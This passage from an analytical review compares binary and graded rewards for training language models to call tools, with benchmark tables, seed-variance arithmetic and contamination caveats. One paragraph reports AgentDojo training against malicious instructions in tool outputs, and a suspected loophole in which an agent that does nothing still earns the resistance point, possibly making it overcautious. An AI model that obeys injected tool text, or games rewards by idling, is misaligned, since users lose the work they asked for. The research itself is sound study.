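| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 86.2 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | 65.4 | 74.4 | 78.3 | 62.2 |

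GRPO raised the overall score by 27 points at 1.5B, 20 at 3B and 16 at 7B. On API-Bank, the gains at the same sizes were 32.5, 15.4 and 2.2 points.

For one 1.5B model, the rest of the training setup evidently mattered more than the kind of reward. In the R2IF experiments by Cheng and colleagues, its non-live calls barely improved under either kind. In the ToolRL experiments, the same model went from 16% to 76% even with the "coarse" reward. These results don't support the conclusion that small models need partial credit and large ones don't.

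The training recipe includes the prompt, which affects the score even before training. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 66.0% of non-live calls right in the tests by Qian and colleagues, 86.5% in those by Zhang and colleagues, and 55.5% in the R2IF tests. Training raised the score by about 20 points, to 86.2%, in the first set of tests, but by only about 3 points, to 89.3%, in the second. Much of the larger gain probably came from learning to work with a particular prompt and output format.

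A gain is therefore hard to interpret without the starting score. A model that already scores near the top of a benchmark has little room to improve, while one that struggles with the format can gain a lot by learning it, without getting better at choosing tools.

### Does reinforcement learning beat SFT on Llama?

On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO did no better than SFT overall (44.10% and 44.16%), but it improved the untrained model by 22 points, slightly more than it improved Qwen2.5-3B. That gain is some evidence against Qian and colleagues' suggestion that Llama adapts less well to GRPO.

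Despite the tie, there was also a trade-off, with GRPO scoring 9 points higher on non-live calls but 16 points lower on rejections. The lower rejection score is enough to explain why its live score was 6.2 points lower.

Other results on the same model favour GRPO. It scored 59.1% on API-Bank, compared with 43.9% for SFT. Its overall BFCL score rose to 46.9% when the weight on correctness was gradually increased during training. The tie may therefore depend on the settings as much as on the model family.

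The 22-point lead over SFT at 7B needs similar caution because SFT lowered that model's call accuracy from 66% to 45%, an unusually poor result. In a separate test on 5,518 ToolACE examples, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference, with 83.2% for reinforcement learning and 82.7% for SFT on written-out reasoning. The ToolRL table also seems to contain a copying error, since the 7B and 3B models have identical scores in six of seven columns after SFT on 400 examples.

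Zhang and colleagues trained two other Llama models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-7B scored well above both after training, which they attribute to Qwen's stronger reasoning. But Qwen also scored higher before training, at 77.0% compared with 72.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so the final scores alone don't show which family learned more.

### A test up to 32B, with repeated runs

The strongest evidence that the benefit extends beyond Qwen comes from a related task, dialogue state tracking. In this task, the model records what a user wants during a conversation, such as a cheap hotel in the north of the city for four people. In *Call, Reward, Repeat*, Ionov, Marshalova and Malykh (2026) had models update this record through function calls. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B on conversations from five datasets, then tested them on a sixth, MultiWOZ.

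The main score is the share of turns at which the whole record is exactly right. This is a demanding test, because a wrong entry stays in the record until a later call replaces it. Here are the results on MultiWOZ 2.1, averaged over five runs:

| Model | SFT (%) | GRPO (%) | Lead of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.0 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 | 41.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9 | 46.5 | 6.6 |

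The lead was statistically significant for the 8B and 32B models, both on this version of MultiWOZ and on a corrected one. Ionov and colleagues also report that GRPO's advantage over SFT grew with size across the Qwen models and was greatest at 14B and 32B. Tool-N1 reports a similar pattern, but it measured the gain over untrained models rather than over SFT.

The results provide little evidence about declining to call. The reward is +1 for correctly making no call, and −1 for calling when the reference has no call or not calling when it has one. But the team drew its GRPO training examples from turns that contained a call, so declining always received −1. The team acknowledges that the penalty may cause over-calling but does not report how often this happened. The main score would miss some over-calling anyway, because an unnecessary call that repeats what the record already contains leaves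 the record unchanged.

### Partial credit on three Qwen models

In the CorrGRPO study, Hu and colleagues trained three models on ToolRL's data. Their graded reward gives credit for arguments only if the tool is right, whereas ToolRL's summed reward can give that credit even when the tool is wrong. When a request needs no call, only the format counts, so a written reply earns 1 and a call earns 0.

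They tested the models on held-out requests from the same data and on API-Bank. These are the shares of completely correct calls, in percent:

| Model | Held-out, untrained | Held-out, GRPO | Held-out, CorrGRPO | API-Bank, untrained | API-Bank, GRPO | API-Bank, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 21.1 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 61.3 | 65.3 |
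| Qwen3-8B | 50.7 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 59.2 |

GRPO improved all three models on the held-out requests, but the improvement didn't always transfer. Qwen3-8B's average on API-Bank stayed the same because the model gained 3.5 and 2.2 points on the first two parts of the benchmark and lost 5.7 on the third.

The held-out percentages are all consistent with a test set of 71 requests. If it had that many, CorrGRPO led GRPO by three requests with Qwen2.5-7B and by one with each of the other models. The API-Bank results are better evidence for the method, though they come from one training run per setting.

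API-Bank also provides an extreme example of how much starting scores can vary. On its first part, Hu and colleagues measured 17.3% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and 79.5% after GRPO. Qian and colleagues used the same model and nearly the same training data, but measured 70.7% before training and 73.9% after. Both sets of percentages are consistent with a test of 399 items, so the two studies probably used the same requests. The reported gain was 62 points in one study and 3 in the other, although the trained models' scores differed by less than 6 points.

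The gain can be small for a model that already scores well, as with the similarity reward in the STAR study. Training with this reward, but without the study's distillation step, raised Qwen3-0.6B from 47.3% to 49.4% on BFCL and from 27.2% to 39.3% on ACEBench. The same kind of training raised Qwen3-8B from 66.3% to 67.7% on BFCL, but its ACEBench score fell slightly, from 72.9% to 72.7%.

### Does the ranking of the rewards hold?

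Most of these results come from models trained with only one kind of reward, so they can't show whether another would have done better. Apart from the dialogue-state study, the tool-calling experiments that compare an all-or-nothing reward with some form of partial credit cover seven starting models:

- Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B
- Qwen3 at 0.6B, 4B and 14B
- Llama-3.2-3B

Even these aren't seven tests of the same question, because the teams gave partial credit for different things. ToolRL's reward is the only graded reward that several teams tested against a strict one. This table gives the winner and its lead in points on BFCL:

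| Model | ToolRL study | MATCH study, all data | R2IF study | STAR study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | – | – | Binary, 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Graded, 9.5 | – | Binary, 2.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Graded, 1.6 | – | Binary, 5.3 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Graded, 8.2 | – | Graded, 2.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | Graded, 3.8 | Graded, 0.9 | – |

The R2IF column uses the average of that study's scores for non-live calls, live calls and rejections. In the ToolRL column, the strict reward still gives a separate point for format.

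The graded reward won six of the nine comparisons. This is weak evidence, because if the two rewards were equally good, the graded one would still win at least six about a quarter of the time by chance. The nine results also aren't independent, because several share a model or training data.

Model size also doesn't predict which reward does better. Results for the three smallest Qwen models are mixed, and the graded reward did better in both comparisons at 7B. If weaker models needed partial credit more, the graded reward should have done best on the smallest models.

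Llama-3.2-3B is the only one of the seven that isn't a Qwen model, so the Llama results come from one small model. Partial credit for the contents of a call helped it in both studies, but credit for the reasoning format lowered its score by about 4 points in the EGPO experiments by Hao and colleagues.

### What can so few runs show?

Only the STAR study reports how much its results varied in this comparison. Its main table has single figures, but an appendix gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations:

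| Reward | BFCL overall (%) | ACEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 50.8 ± 0.1 | 37.4 ± 0.9 |
| ToolRL | 49.0 ± 0.1 | 43.0 ± 1.5 |
| Similarity | 51.8 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.9 |

The binary reward's lead on BFCL and ToolRL's lead on ACEBench are both large compared with this variation, so for this model the ranking seems to depend on the benchmark. But Ni and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model for each seed. If they only repeated the evaluation, the ranges don't include the variation between training runs.

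Chance could easily account for many of the single-run differences. In the dialogue-state study, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points. If it is 2 points for a typical tool-calling experiment, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. Four of the eight single-run gaps in the comparison above are smaller than that.

Showing that the ranking changes with size is harder still, because it requires comparing the gap between rewards on one model with the gap on another. With one run per reward on each model, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of 4 points. Five runs per reward on each model would reduce it to 1.8 points.

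Ionov and colleagues also compared two rewards for dialogue state tracking. A full-match reward gave 1 for an exactly right call and 0 for any other. A partial-match reward gave credit for the share of reference arguments the call got right, provided it used the right function. The full-match reward did better on every model and with every amount of training data they tried.

They attribute this to the test, which also requires an exact match. But their partial-match reward does not penalise extra arguments, and this flaw could explain part of the result. Suppose a user wants to book the Archway House hotel, in the north, for four people, for four nights from Friday. A call with those five details and an invented price range earns the maximum partial-match reward, but 0 under the full-match reward. The invented price range makes the user's record wrong, so the model fails the test at that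 turn.

Under ToolRL's reward, the extra argument would lower the score because it reduces the overlap of parameter names. The dialogue-state result is therefore evidence against one form of partial credit, and a stronger test would include a penalty for extra arguments.

### Do the models learn to use new tools?

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model will handle unfamiliar tools, especially if the model has seen the questions before. Ni and colleagues warn that models trained on public data may have seen BFCL's non-live requests. The live requests were meant to reduce this problem, but they have been public for over two years, so newer models could have seen them too.

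In the Tool-N1 experiments, training raised the 7B model's score by 13 points on live requests but by only 3 on non-live ones. The binary reward's lead over the reward with function-name credit was also larger on live requests. This pattern could arise because contamination raised the untrained model's non-live score, or because live requests are harder. Either way, the non-live set is poorly suited to comparing rewards when the model already gets most of it right.

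Contamination affects the size of a gain more directly than the ranking of two rewards, since the models trained with each reward start from the same model. It would bias the ranking only if one reward made the model better at recalling answers it had seen than the other did.

Qian and colleagues took some care to make their models read tool descriptions. A quarter of their training examples came from a dataset, Hammer, that replaces the names of tools and parameters with random ones, so the model can't rely on familiar names. They then gave the trained models a web search tool and tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several facts:

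| Model | Untrained (%) | SFT (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.8 | 23.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0 | 49.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 30.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.4 | 48.8 | 52.0 |

GRPO improved all four models. The percentages are consistent with a set of 125 questions, which would mean the 7B model answered three more correctly after training. SFT more than halved that model's score, so the main advantage of reinforcement learning at 7B in this experiment was that it preserved what the model could already do.

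A change of format had a similar effect in the STAR study. SFT on JSON calls cut Qwen3-0.6B's score from 27.2% to 2.1% on ACEBench, which uses a different syntax, whereas reinforcement learning with the similarity reward raised the score.

The dialogue-state study gives some evidence of transfer to a new subject. MultiWOZ's functions were new to the models, but the training data had covered restaurants, hotels and taxis under other names. The training data had no functions for trains. On train bookings, GRPO beat SFT by 11.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B. In the other four subjects, its lead was at most 4.9 points for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen. But at 3B, the lead on trains was only 2 points.

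Transfer can also fail badly. Hu and colleagues trained agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where tool outputs can contain malicious instructions. An agent earned 1 for completing the user's task and another 1 if the attack failed. They then tested the agents on Agent Security Bench without further training. These are the success rates on tasks without an attack, in percent:

| Model | AgentDojo, untrained | AgentDojo, GRPO | Agent Security Bench, untrained | Agent Security Bench, GRPO |
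|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.6 | 52.4 | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1 | 90.5 | 64.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 85.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The 7B model's success rate more than doubled in the environment where it trained but fell by more than half in the other. The AgentDojo figures come from only 21 tasks, but the other benchmark had 400. The training may have made this model too cautious, since an agent that does nothing still earns the point for resisting an attack, but the success rates alone aren't enough to confirm this. With CorrGRPO instead of GRPO, the same model kept 59.8% on the second benchmark, so the reward didn't make the loss unavoidable.

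### What is known about much larger models?

Apart from the dialogue-state study, the largest model in the reward comparisons is the 14-billion-parameter financial assistant in the ToolRLA study. NVIDIA researchers took part in the Tool-N1 study and an Alibaba team wrote the STAR paper, but both studies compared their rewards on small models.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the tool-use reward for a model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. The reward follows ToolRL's, with one point for format and partial credit for the contents of each call. The format rule allows either tool calls or a written reply after the reasoning, so the model can decline to call a tool. But the printed formula for tool names has the same 0/0 problem as ToolRL's.

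This shows that a developer considered ToolRL's reward practical at that scale, but not that partial credit beat a binary reward there. Similarly, Microsoft's choice of a binary reward for a 27B model doesn't show that a binary reward works better at that size. None of the reward comparisons used a frontier model, so they provide no direct evidence about which reward would suit one.

Researchers could extend the comparison to 32B using code by Laskar and colleagues, which can switch between a graded and a binary reward. The graded reward gives 0.2 for a readable call, up to 0.3 for the right tool names and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call. The Fahrenheit call from the earlier weather example would earn 0.83, and the call to the wrong tool would earn 0.2. Running both settings five times on each of the team's six Qwen3 models would take 60 training runs.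 These runs would show whether the ranking changes with size within the Qwen3 family, but not whether it holds in other families.
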